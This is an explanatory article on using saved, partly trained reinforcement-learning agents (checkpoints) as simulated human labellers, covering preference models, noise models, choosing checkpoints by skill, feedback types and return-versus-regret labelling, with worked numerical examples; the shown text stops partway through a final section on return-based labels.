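# Policy checkpoints as simulated human labellers in reinforcement-learning research

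## What a checkpoint labeller is and why researchers use one

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns a task by trial and error, receiving numerical rewards when it does well. Some agents also learn from people, who rate what the agent does, compare two of its attempts, or take over when it fails. Research on these agents takes a lot of human time, so researchers often replace the person with a saved, partly trained agent. The saved agent is called a checkpoint, and a simulated person whose actions or judgements come from a checkpoint is called a checkpoint labeller.

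In *Q-OIL*, for example, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on several manipulation tasks, including one called Lift, in which the arm has to pick up an object. When the arm stopped making progress, a half-trained agent took over, moved it for a while and handed it back, and the learner trained on the result. The agent replaced the person who would hold a controller and do this in a laboratory experiment. It completed its task in roughly 50–70% of attempts. The researchers chose that range to match the success rates in their experiments with real people, since a flawless agent would have been more skilled than the people it replaced.

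### Policies, returns and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A policy π is the rule that picks the actions: π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from time t onwards:

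$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The value function V<sup>π</sup>(s) is the expected return when the agent follows policy π from state s. The action value Q<sup>π</sup>(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. The advantage, A<sup>π</sup>(s, a) = Q<sup>π</sup>(s, a) − V<sup>π</sup>(s), measures how much better or worse action a is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

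Suppose Lift gives a reward of 1 on success and 0 before then, with γ = 0.99, and from some state the current policy reliably succeeds 50 steps later. The value of that state is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.61. If an action nudges the object out of reach, so that success takes 80 steps, its action value is 0.99<sup>80</sup>, or about 0.45, and its advantage is about −0.16.

The superscript π indicates that a value function forecasts the return of one particular policy, which matters for simulated labellers. If a half-trained arm rarely recovers an object that has rolled away, an accurate value function for its policy gives that state a low value, even though a better policy would easily finish the job from there. Researchers who want a common standard can instead train a reference policy to completion and use its value estimates, usually written V* and Q*.

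Training gradually changes a policy's parameters, the numbers inside its neural network. A checkpoint is a copy of those parameters saved during training. Loading it always restores the policy as it was at that point, with the same action probabilities in every state. Many algorithms train a value network alongside the policy, so the saved file may also contain a network that can be used to score others' behaviour.

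### Forms of feedback and the Bradley-Terry model

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts human feedback along nine dimensions, a few of which are enough to distinguish the common forms. A rating, such as a thumbs-down or three out of five, evaluates one piece of behaviour by itself. A pairwise preference is relative, because the labeller watches two clips and picks the better one. In a demonstration, the labeller performs the task, without necessarily having seen the learner try it. A correction also shows how to act, but it responds to something the learner did.

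An intervention is a period in which the labeller takes control from the learner. The labeller's actions during that period are corrections. The labeller also chooses when to intervene, whereas someone who answers queries responds to whatever the system selects. Metz and colleagues note that silence is informative too, since a person who could have stepped in and did not may have been content. A simulation of an intervening person therefore needs both a gate, which is the rule for when to take over, and a corrective policy, which chooses the actions during the takeover.

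For pairwise preferences there is a standard piece of mathematics. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and fitted a reward function to their choices. They used the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability of a choice to the total reward in each clip. If R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub> are the estimated rewards summed over the two clips, then

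$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Suppose the arm moves toward the object in clip 1, and the estimated rewards for its three steps are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. In clip 2 the arm only hovers, and the estimated rewards are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The sums are 2.0 and 1.0. The formula gives e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), so the model predicts that a labeller will choose clip 1 about 73% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the sums, so sums of 12 and 11 would also give 73%.

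Fitting the reward function means adjusting it until the model gives high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. Here that is 0.31 if the labeller picked clip 1 and 1.31 if they picked clip 2, so a surprising answer changes the estimate more. An answer of "equally good" counts half for each clip, and Christiano and colleagues dropped pairs that the labeller could not compare.

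The plain model implies that people almost never err when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they assumed a 10% chance that any given answer is random. This lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps the predicted probability at 95%. The formula can also be used in reverse, to generate artificial choices from a known reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) simulates noisy preferences this way.

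### Why researchers replace people

The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds on an average comparison, and each experiment with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. That is manageable for showing once that a method works, but developing algorithms takes many more runs. Testing six algorithms on three tasks with five random seeds each takes 90 runs, or 45 to 450 hours of human time at those rates, and researchers have to repeat the runs whenever they change a setting. They can avoid the wait by using a simulated labeller, which answers immediately.

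Real label collection can be much larger than that. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind project in which people gave instructions to agents in a simulated 3D house during five-minute episodes. Raters then browsed the recordings and marked moments when the agent moved towards the goal or away from it. They made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode. At five minutes each, the recordings total about 30,000 hours.

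Such a collection also doesn't stay useful for long. Abramson and colleagues call the annotation process "expensive, dynamic, and local". A reward model fitted to the annotations is reliable only for behaviour close to what people annotated, and an agent's behaviour moves away from that as it improves. When the team worked only on tower building, they collected and annotated 55,000 episodes with one agent, trained a better agent on that data, and then gathered another 66,000 episodes with the new agent.

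*An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (2021) lists four difficulties with human participants. They cost money, they take hours, they vary in knowledge, accuracy and teaching style, and their sessions can't be repeated exactly. By the tenth session, a volunteer may have learned the agent's habits or grown bored, so the order in which a researcher tests the algorithms can affect the comparison between them. A simulated user returns to its starting condition after every run. The researcher can also set its accuracy to exactly 70%, which would be hard to do with a volunteer, and hold it there while varying how often the simulated user is available, or the reverse.

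A known reward function also makes scoring simpler. On a benchmark task, the researcher can hide the true reward from the learner and use it afterwards to measure the learner's performance. If the simulated labels came from that same reward, a poor score means learning failed. With a real person, a poor score is harder to interpret, because the learner may have correctly learned something the person wanted but the reward function left out. Lee and colleagues give this and speed as their reasons for building a benchmark without people.

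A simulated user requires an existing solution, as *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* acknowledges, so it can test a learner only on problems that someone has already solved. Checkpoints trained on a task reward have the same limit, which is a problem because human feedback is most valuable on tasks for which nobody can write a reward function. The DeepMind project gives some idea of how much the two kinds of task can differ. Agents that Abramson and colleagues trained on programmed rewards for six test tasks did well on those tasks but scored poorly when people judged them on requests that other people had made up. The experiment used the rewards to train the agents directly, not to produce labels, so applying its result to simulated labellers is an inference.

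### Three uses of a checkpoint, and the scripted oracle

Checkpoints appear in studies of human feedback in three different roles, and it pays to ask of any given study which one is meant.

Often a checkpoint only produces behaviour for people to label. Policies from several stages of training supply attempts that range from hopeless to good. In the tower-building work, which is close to this, each agent generated episodes, people marked them, and the marks were used to train the next agent. Because the judgements are human, the saved policy is not a checkpoint labeller, and results of this kind are evidence about learning from people.

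In the Lift example, the half-trained agent supplied corrective actions. In the DeepMind project, a person did this job. In some episodes a second human, the co-pilot, watched through the agent's viewpoint with instructions to take over after a prominent failure, complete the task and give control back. A saved policy doing the co-pilot's job would be a checkpoint labeller. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* mentions earlier work in which agents first learned a task on their own and then trained other learners, with randomly varying accuracy and availability. This role depends on how often the checkpoint succeeds and by what route, and doesn't require it to judge whether the learner was doing well.

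A simulated labeller can judge through a value function without choosing an action itself. It can rate a clip as good if V rises between the start and the end, prefer whichever of two clips ends in the more valuable state, or object to an action with a negative advantage. Skill at judging is separate from skill at the task, because the policy and the value network usually have different parameters and make different errors. Even a value network that perfectly forecasts a weak policy's return may still be poor at predicting what a competent person would think.

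A single simulated person can mix these sources. In the runs by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the half-trained checkpoint moves the arm, but the value estimates of a fully trained reference policy determine when it can do so. Calling that supervisor "60% skilled" would describe its corrections but not its timing, which depends on a much better policy.

A scripted oracle is a short program that computes its answers from the task's true reward function, without using a trained policy. Christiano and colleagues used one in place of human contractors for comparison. The program immediately selected whichever clip had earned more reward in the underlying task and recorded a tie when the rewards were equal, which happened fairly often in Atari games because many clips contain no reward. Such an oracle can rate and compare behaviour, but it cannot take over from a failing learner because a reward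 function scores actions rather than choosing them.

The two kinds of simulated labeller also differ in the errors they make. A plain oracle makes none by the standard of the true reward, though researchers can add errors by flipping some of its answers at random. A checkpoint's errors are concentrated where its training left gaps. If it never learned to grasp an object from the left, for example, it will fail at most grasps from that side, in much the same way each time. With enough data, a learner can average out random flips, but more data from the same checkpoint only repeats the same errors. Success with a noisy oracle therefore doesn't show that an algorithm can cope with a checkpoint, or vice versa.

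The oracle applies the reward function directly, and the usual kind of checkpoint was trained on it, so neither provides independent information about what a person would want.

### What a study without people can support

If algorithm A beats algorithm B on Lift with a checkpoint labeller, the researcher knows that A made better use of that policy's corrections at the moments the gate selected. This is enough to support many useful claims, such as that the software works, that a learner can tolerate corrections that fail a third of the time, or that its performance drops as the labeller gets worse.

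Concluding that A would also beat B with people requires assuming that real people do not differ from the checkpoint in ways that would change which algorithm does better. That may be true, but the simulated runs cannot show it. The simulation also cannot support claims about the people themselves, such as how many takeovers they will tolerate before losing interest or whether two of them would step in at the same moment, because the researcher programmed in any tiredness or disagreement it contains.

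Papers that directly address how well simulated users stand in for people mostly make modest claims. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* describes the results as "indicative" and proposes reserving human trials for agents that are complete or stable. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi go further, reporting that results with simulated oracles can differ from results with human users and listing the lack of human-like oracles among the field's open problems. Their warning concerns simulated oracles in general, so applying it to checkpoint labellers is an inference.

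Christiano and colleagues found that, on some tasks, agents trained on human comparisons did better than agents trained on the true reward. They suggest that people's answers can yield a better-shaped reward, which gives the learner more guidance along the way. A labeller that only reproduces the true reward would not provide that benefit, and a researcher who relied on it could reject an algorithm that would have done well with people.

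## Choosing a checkpoint with the right level of skill

To build a checkpoint labeller, a researcher trains an agent on the task's true reward and saves a copy at regular intervals. The researcher then measures each copy's success rate over many attempts at the task and chooses one whose rate falls within a chosen range as the labeller.

The researcher has to measure each copy's skill because training time is a poor guide to it. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, saved copies of agents that were learning eight Atari games with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. In six of the games they saved a copy every 50 updates. In Seaquest the agent improved so quickly that they saved one every five updates, and in Enduro it scored nothing for the first 3,000 updates. Strouse, McKee and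 colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, instead chose their average-skilled copy by its score, using the one from when the agent reached half of its final reward.

A measured success rate is also an estimate. If a copy's true success rate is 60%, the standard error over 100 attempts is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the measured rate will usually fall between 50% and 70%. With 20 attempts, it could easily fall between 40% and 80%. A researcher who tests dozens of copies should measure the chosen one again on fresh attempts, since some copies' measured rates will land in the band by luck.

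Teegavarapu and colleagues matched their band of 50–70% to people, but elsewhere in the same paper they put the success of both the human corrections and the learner's final policy at about 70–80%. They don't reconcile the two figures, which may measure different things, but a checkpoint at 50% could be well below the people it represents. Human success is also hard to define here because the learner controls the robot for much of an intervention session. The outcome therefore depends partly on the learner's skill, whereas the outcome for a checkpoint that does the whole task alone depends only on the checkpoint's.

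Some tasks yield no usable checkpoint. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected checkpoint data for Lift and for Can, in which a robot arm moves a drink can from one bin to another. They left out three harder simulated tasks because their reinforcement-learning algorithm couldn't solve them even after substantial tuning. Teegavarapu and colleagues later had checkpoints for one of the three, Square, in which the arm puts a square nut on a rod.

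### Adding noise to a trained policy

An older way to make a weak labeller is to take a good policy and spoil some of its actions. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, did this to simulate demonstrators in small grid worlds. With a set of |A| possible actions, their demonstrator chooses action a in state s with probability

$$\pi(a|s) = \rho\,\pi^*(a|s) + \frac{1-\rho}{|A|}$$

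where π* is the trained policy and ρ is the expertise level. At ρ = 1 the demonstrator follows the trained policy exactly, and at ρ = 0 it acts at random. For continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, their model instead widens the spread of the trained policy's actions as expertise falls.

This needs only one trained policy, and the researcher can adjust ρ smoothly instead of searching through saved copies. However, the success rate can be very different from ρ. Suppose there are five actions, the trained policy always picks the right one, and the task needs 20 right actions in a row. At ρ = 0.9, the demonstrator acts correctly 92% of the time at each step, but finishes the task only 0.92<sup>20</sup>, or 19%, of the time. To get 60% success, the researcher would have to raise ρ to about 0.97. If the agent could undo its mistakes, it could succeed as often with much more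 noise, so the researcher still has to measure the success rate.

The noise can also depend on the state. Boltzmann rationality, a standard model of imperfect choice, makes better options exponentially more likely, with a constant β that sets how reliably the person picks them. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaced the constant with a function β(s). A simulated person could then be reliable when carrying an object but unreliable when grasping it. This reproduces some of a checkpoint's uneven skill without the weaknesses that happen to arise in training, but someone has to decide, or learn from data, where the simulated person should be weak.

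### The same success rate, different help

Consider a task with two stages, in which a robot arm must grasp a part and then insert it into a slot. Two labellers each complete the whole task 60% of the time:

| Labeller | Passes the grasp | Passes the insertion | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Noisy expert | 77.5% | 77.5% | 60% |

Matching a checkpoint and a noisy expert by overall success does not show how often each fails at a given stage. Suppose each takeover covers only the stage where the learner is stuck. If the learner keeps dropping the part, the checkpoint gets it past the grasp every time, while the noisy expert fails in 22.5% of takeovers. If the learner can grasp but can't insert, the checkpoint fails in 40% of takeovers and the noisy expert still fails in 22.5%.

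The difference between a noisy expert and a checkpoint can distort a comparison of algorithms. Suppose algorithm A learns grasping quickly but needs help with insertion, while algorithm B learns insertion quickly but needs help with grasping. The noisy expert helps both equally well. The checkpoint succeeds in 60% of its takeovers for A and all of its takeovers for B, so B may score higher only because the checkpoint is better at grasping than at insertion.

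In a similarly structured experiment, Beliaev and colleagues joined three grid-world tasks in a row and simulated three demonstrators, each expert in one task and close to random in the other two. In the noisiest setting they report, the demonstrators averaged a reward of 0.40, and the best scored 0.44. A learner that estimated each demonstrator's skill state by state reached 0.70, because it could learn each task from the demonstrator who was expert in it. A version that gave each demonstrator a single skill level did poorly.

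It is sensible to measure a checkpoint labeller's success at each stage of the task, and better still to measure it from states where learners actually get stuck. A labeller takes over mid-task, sometimes with the arm in a position that the checkpoint never reached in training, and its success rate from the normal starting position may poorly predict its success from such a state.

### Errors that repeat

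Repeated attempts also help a noisy expert more than a checkpoint. Suppose the checkpoint in the example always inserts the part when it lies flat and always fails when it is tilted, and the part is tilted 40% of the time. If the learner gets stuck with a tilted part, three takeovers will produce three failures, and the learner will never see a solution. The noisy expert makes its errors independently, so its chance of showing the learner at least one success in three tries is 1 − 0.225<sup>3</sup>, or about 99%. Real checkpoints tend to be less extreme, since their actions are often partly random.

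People seem closer to the checkpoint in this respect. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter who takes route A four days running although route B is better. Under Boltzmann rationality, each choice depends only on the rewards, so the model still predicts B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan assign probabilities to whole policies instead:

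$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

Here J(π) is the policy's expected return. Good policies start out more probable than bad ones, but after four days of route A, most of the probability has moved to policies that choose A, so the prediction is also A.

They tested this on records of people playing a game based on Overcooked, in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Their model predicted the players' actions far more accurately than Boltzmann rationality did, and about as well as a model trained on much more human data. A checkpoint is a single fixed policy, so it has the same kind of consistency. The study covered people playing a game, so applying its results to people who correct a robot is an inference. It also does not show whether a checkpoint makes errors in the same situations as a person.

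Some evidence suggests that the simpler noise model can be good enough. Beliaev and colleagues also applied their method to demonstrations of Square by six human operators of varying ability, treating each operator as a noisy version of one good policy. Over seven combinations of operators, their learner averaged 66% success, against 62% for the strongest rival method. Letting an operator's skill vary from state to state did not improve the results. However, they aimed to learn from existing human data, and a model can be useful for that without being a realistic substitute for the operators.

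### What the labeller shares with the learner

A checkpoint often comes from the same laboratory, and sometimes the same code, as the agents it will teach. Teegavarapu and colleagues built both their reference policies and their learners on RLPD, an algorithm that combines new experience with stored data. They don't say which training run supplied the corrective checkpoint, but if it was made in the same way as the reference policies, it would share the learner's algorithm, reward and perhaps network architecture.

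This could give the learner and the checkpoint the same blind spots. If reward arrives only when the task succeeds, and random movements almost never succeed from the left side of the table, neither agent will learn much about that side. When the learner gets stuck there, the gate will hand control to the checkpoint, which will get stuck too. A person would just pick the object up, so the simulation would understate how useful human help is.

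The bias could also go the other way, because the checkpoint's corrections are movements that a network like the learner's can already produce, which may make them easier to learn. By contrast, Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded that people tended to follow a different solution from the one the learner settled on, such as grasping from the other side. They did not measure how much a checkpoint's blind spots overlap with a learner's, so both effects are inferences from how such agents are made, and this evidence doesn't show which is larger.

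A checkpoint may also have better information than a person. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' simulated experiments, participants watched two camera views and used a handheld controller to move the gripper in three directions and open or close it. A checkpoint trained on the simulator's internal state has the exact position of every object, even when the gripper hides the object from both cameras. It may also be able to turn the gripper, which the participants could not do. A 60% success rate achieved with these advantages overstates how skilled the policy would be without them.

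Researchers can remove some of these common origins, though each change removes only part of the problem:

- **Another random seed** gives the network different starting values and may lead to different habits. Strouse and colleagues use the example of two players who meet head-on and can pass on either side. Independently trained agents may settle on different sides, but they still have the same algorithm, reward and inputs.
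- **Another algorithm or architecture** should explore differently and so leave different gaps. It would still pursue the same reward, including anything the reward gets wrong.
- **Limited observations**, such as camera images in place of exact positions, bring the checkpoint closer to what a person can see. The researcher has to retrain it and measure its success again.

Limiting a policy's observations can lower its success rate on one task and raise it on another. Mandlekar and colleagues trained BC-RNN, an imitation algorithm with memory, on exact object positions and then on images. With images, success fell from 65% to 42% on a two-arm transfer task with data from several people, but rose from 19% to 67% on a tool-hanging task with data from one skilled person. These policies learned from human demonstrations and were not used as labellers, but the results suggest that changing a policy's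 inputs changes which tasks are hard for it, as well as its general level of skill.

Cooperative games show how dependent a learner can become on one partner's habits. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) reports that Overcooked agents trained without human data did very well when paired with themselves but drastically worse with a model of a human player. In *NestRL* (2026), agents that had learned together succeeded every time with their training partners and 18.75% of the time with unfamiliar ones. The NestRL agents could adapt to each other and develop private signals. A frozen checkpoint can't, so the result is only an analogy for a learner that has fitted itself to one labeller.

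Testing with new labellers produced by the same procedure would catch only some of this dependence. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) describes an agent trained with 16 partners of varied style and skill, including intermediate checkpoints, and evaluated with 16 others produced the same way. Such a test can show whether the agent copes with unfamiliar partners, but it would not detect reliance on a habit that all 32 share.

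### Is a half-trained agent like a less skilled person?

Most of the relevant evidence comes from studies that used checkpoints for other purposes. Brown and colleagues wanted to infer a goal from poor demonstrations and then outperform the demonstrator. They trained a PPO agent on simulated walking and running robots, saved a checkpoint every five training steps, recorded one attempt by each checkpoint and ranked the attempts by true return. They then used the Bradley-Terry model to fit a reward function that gave higher totals to higher-ranked attempts, and trained a new PPO agent on it. This method, T-REX, also worked on Atari, where the new agent beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games.

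They also replaced parts of this simulation with people. When the demonstrations came from novice human players, still ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best human attempt in three of five games. When crowd workers ranked pairs of the checkpoints' attempts, their labels agreed with the true order in 63–88% of pairs, and T-REX outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games. The method still worked after each change, though somewhat less well. The first comparison is loose because the human demonstrations covered a different set of games.

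Brown and colleagues also ranked the robots' attempts by training time alone. On most of the robot tests, the results were comparable to those from the true ranking. Later checkpoints were therefore usually better on those tasks, which supports using training time as a rough order of skill within one run. These results don't show whether early checkpoints fail the way novices do.

Strouse and colleagues came closer to testing checkpoints against people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, was meant to produce an agent that could cooperate with strangers in the soup-cooking game. They trained 32 agents, each playing with copies of itself, and kept three checkpoints of each: the untrained network, the checkpoint that had reached half of the final reward, and the fully trained agent. They then trained a new agent with these 96 frozen partners, so it had to adapt to all of them.

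In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained in different ways. Teams that included the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soup, and people preferred that agent to the others, one of which had trained with an imitation of human players. Without the earlier checkpoints, the Fictitious Co-Play agent averaged 4.7 deliveries with a model of a human player instead of 10.6, and it also did significantly worse with real people.

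The recordings offer slight evidence that half-trained agents resemble inexperienced people. People rarely moved, and Strouse and colleagues note that such behaviour was present in the training pool but is unfamiliar to agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves or with one another. However, variety in the pool may explain much of the benefit. When the pool contained only fully trained agents, varying their network architecture raised the average with the human model from 4.7 to 7.0, and architecture has no obvious connection to human inexperience. The study also tested what an agent gained from practising with 96 partners, not whether any one of them would make a good substitute for a person.

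A partly trained checkpoint probably behaves differently from a novice human operator. The novice already knows which bin the can belongs in and mainly struggles to move the robot arm there, while an agent early in training may not have learned either the goal or how to control the arm. In Mandlekar and colleagues' data, less proficient operators' demonstrations took longer, but a checkpoint with 60% success may finish quickly when it succeeds and otherwise not finish at all.

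Their comparison of six learning algorithms on Can suggests that such differences affect how well algorithms learn. With checkpoint data, BCQ, which learns from stored actions and rewards, did best at 75% success. With demonstrations from six people, it fell to 63%, fifth of the six algorithms, while BC-RNN, which adds memory to plain imitation, rose from 69% to 100%. Memory may account for part of this change, because a person's next move can depend on what they have already tried. Adding memory raised success by 14 points on the human data and by 4 on the checkpoint data.

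The comparison was not designed to isolate the effect of whether demonstrations came from people or checkpoints. The checkpoint data contained 300 attempts from every checkpoint, from poor to expert, while the human data contained 300 demonstrations in total, and the researchers did not match the two groups for skill. A cleaner test would choose checkpoints and people with the same success rate at each stage of the task, and give every algorithm the same number of demonstrations from each group.

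## Turning a checkpoint into ratings, preferences and corrections

A researcher needs a rule to turn a checkpoint's actions or value estimates into ratings or preferences. Two reasonable rules can give opposite labels for the same pair of clips.

### Six types of feedback from one set of agents

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) wrote software that simulates six types of feedback and tested it in ten environments. In six, a simulated body learns to walk, run or swim; in one, a robot arm moves an object; and in three, a car drives through traffic. They trained several agents for each environment and kept the best four as experts. They then recorded behaviour from 20 checkpoints saved during the experts' training and cut it into segments of at most 50 steps, with 10,000 segments in each dataset.

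| Feedback | What the software does | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores a segment from 1 to 10 by its discounted return | True reward |
| Comparison | Prefers the segment with the higher return | True reward |
| Description | Groups similar state-action pairs and gives each group its average reward | True reward |
| Descriptive preference | Prefers the group with the higher average reward | True reward |
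| Correction | Returns to the start of a segment and lets an expert play it again | Expert's actions, filtered by true reward |
| Demonstration | Shows the expert's version without the original segment | Expert's actions, filtered by true reward |

To rate segments, the software divides the range of returns in the dataset into ten bins of equal width. If returns run from 0 to 200, a segment with a return of 130 gets a 7. If the best segment had earned 400 instead, the same segment would get a 4. A rating therefore depends on which checkpoints supplied the rest of the data.

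For comparisons, the software leaves out any pair of segments whose returns differ by less than 10% of the standard deviation of returns. With a standard deviation of 50, segments that earned 100 and 104 would not be compared. This removes the closest pairs, which a person would have to decide between or mark as equal.

To make a correction, the software resets the simulator to the state in which the segment began and lets each of the four experts play from there. It keeps the attempt with the highest discounted return, but only if that return is higher than the original segment's. If the simulator can't return to a saved state, the software can instead query an expert for its action at a single step. Demonstrations reuse the successful attempts, but the reward model learns from demonstrations by comparing them with random behaviour.

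Only corrections and demonstrations use a checkpoint's skill. A scripted oracle produces the other four types of feedback from the true reward, even though checkpoints produced the behaviour being labelled. The corrections come from the best available checkpoints, unlike those of Teegavarapu and colleagues, whose half-trained agent often failed. A person can't try four solutions and submit the best one, or withdraw a correction that made things worse. Because corrections that don't improve a segment are filtered out, the learner gets no correction for a bad segment that none of the experts can improve.

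### What the comparison of feedback types found

Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each type of feedback, then trained new agents on those reward models. Without added errors in the feedback, some types produced agents as good as the experts in three environments. In other environments, such as Swimmer and Ant, the new agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, though demonstrations worked best in Swimmer. Other types matched or beat comparisons, the form researchers use most.

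The correlation between each reward model's scores and the true reward was high for most feedback types but lower for corrections and demonstrations, which depend on what the experts did. However, this correlation was a poor predictor of how well the trained agents performed. In Humanoid, agents came close to expert performance with reward models that correlated weakly with the true reward, while in Ant, agents were disappointing despite a high correlation. A researcher who judged simulated feedback only by this correlation could discard feedback that is effective for training agents.

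Averaging the reward models from all six types matched the best single type in HalfCheetah, but did no better than the average type in Walker2d. In preliminary runs on HalfCheetah, mixtures without corrections generally did better.

Each simulated description gives the average true reward for a small group of states and actions. No person could supply 10,000 such numbers accurately, so these results don't show that researchers should ask people for descriptions. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice. They consider their method's main limitation to be that ratings and descriptions follow the true reward exactly, while corrections come from experts that may fall short of the best possible play. If ratings work better than corrections in this simulation, the reason could be the type of feedback or the quality of its source.

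### A trained agent as a critic

A policy can also judge another agent's actions directly. Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, used a policy this way to study TAMER, a method in which a person responds to an agent's individual actions, usually with +1 or −1. TAMER learns to predict the person's response to each action in each state and chooses the action with the highest predicted response. It doesn't plan ahead, because it assumes the person has already considered the long-term consequences.

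Karalus and Lindner wanted to know whether TAMER would learn faster if people could explain their criticism. After a bad move, a person might suggest a counterfactual action (turning left would have been better) or a counterfactual state (moving forward would have been right if the agent had been facing the goal).

To test this without people, they trained an agent with PPO until it could solve each of three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and finding a goal in a grid. They calculated the plain feedback and the explanations from the agent's policy. The simplest such rule labels an action as approved if the trained agent would have chosen it and as disapproved otherwise.

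They made this feedback less ideal with two settings. Feedback frequency sets how often the labeller responds, and feedback quality sets how much of its feedback is random. In the low-quality test, they set quality to 0.75. If that means a quarter of the responses were random, about 87.5% of the plain +1 or −1 responses would still have been right, since a random choice is right half the time. This makes the labeller a noisy expert of the kind described in the previous section.

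Counterfactual actions sped up learning even when the feedback was less frequent or less accurate. Counterfactual states also helped overall, but they had trouble matching plain TAMER in the low-quality test. Karalus and Lindner attribute this to how they created faulty explanations, which was to pick an action or state at random. There are far more states than actions, so a random state was less likely to be useful. A person who gave a bad example would probably still choose a situation similar to the current one, so counterfactual states might work better with human mistakes than with these random ones.

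Karalus and Lindner call their labeller "far from a perfect simulation of human feedback". They still expected the benefits to carry over to people, but said that only studies with human trainers could settle the question. They also did not count the mental effort of thinking up an explanation, which could offset some of the time saved.

### Judging by return or by regret

The ratings and comparisons in the pipeline by Metz and colleagues depend only on the reward earned during the segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return. They argue that it leaves out something people care about, namely how good the agent's situation was at the start and end of the clip. They propose using regret instead, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. If the outcome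 of every action is certain and there is no discounting, the regret of a segment σ that runs from state s<sub>0</sub> to state s<sub>L</sub> is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r_t + V^*(s_L)\right)$$

The first term is the most reward the agent could have earned from the starting state. The bracket adds what it actually earned to the most it could still earn afterwards. The difference is the regret, the reward the agent lost through poor play, so perfect play has a regret of zero.

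Suppose a robot arm gets one point for each part it puts in a box before time runs out. In clip A, the parts start neatly laid out, and a perfect policy could box ten. The arm boxes three, knocks two onto the floor and leaves five that it could still box. In clip B, the parts start in a tangle, so even a perfect policy could box only six in the time left. The arm untangles them without wasting a movement, boxes one and leaves five that it could still box.

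| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible score from the start | 10 | 6 |
| Points earned during the clip | 3 | 1 |
| Best possible score from the end | 5 | 5 |
| Regret | 10 − (3 + 5) = 2 | 6 − (1 + 5) = 0 |

A labeller that uses return prefers clip A by two points, and one that uses regret prefers clip B by two points. With noise from the Bradley-Terry model, each would choose its preferred clip about 88% of the time. A labeller that used only the value of the final state would rate the clips equally.

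Knox and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare clips of a simple delivery task on a grid, and regret predicted the workers' preferences better than partial return did. This supports regret as the better basis for simulated preferences, although the result comes from one kind of task. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good play, which Knox and colleagues say is less likely for people with little expertise.

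Chance also complicates the choice between partial return and regret. When outcomes are uncertain, Knox and colleagues remove the effect of luck by defining regret as the sum of −A*(s, a) over the segment, where A* is the advantage under the best possible policy. Buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins, so a clip of a winning purchase would score badly on regret but well on partial return. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and on how the researcher asks the question.

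The two rules always agree if outcomes are certain and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. A researcher can therefore avoid much of the problem by comparing whole attempts. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this on the grounds that return-based labels for short clips do not match human judgements. However, one preference between two long attempts gives the learner little information about which moments led to that preference.

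*SP3O* (2026) reports that return remains the usual assumption in this field and proposes a compromise. Its preference model accounts for future reward but assumes the labeller knows less about how the environment works than the regret model assumes.

### What error-free return labels leave out

Knox and colleagues also proved that return-based preferences can lack information a learner needs, however many preferences it receives. In one of their examples, an agent can choose a safe action worth 0 points or a risky one with an even chance of winning 11 points or losing 10. The risky action averages 0.5 points, so it is better. If the prize is 9 points instead, the risky action averages −0.5 and the safe one is better.

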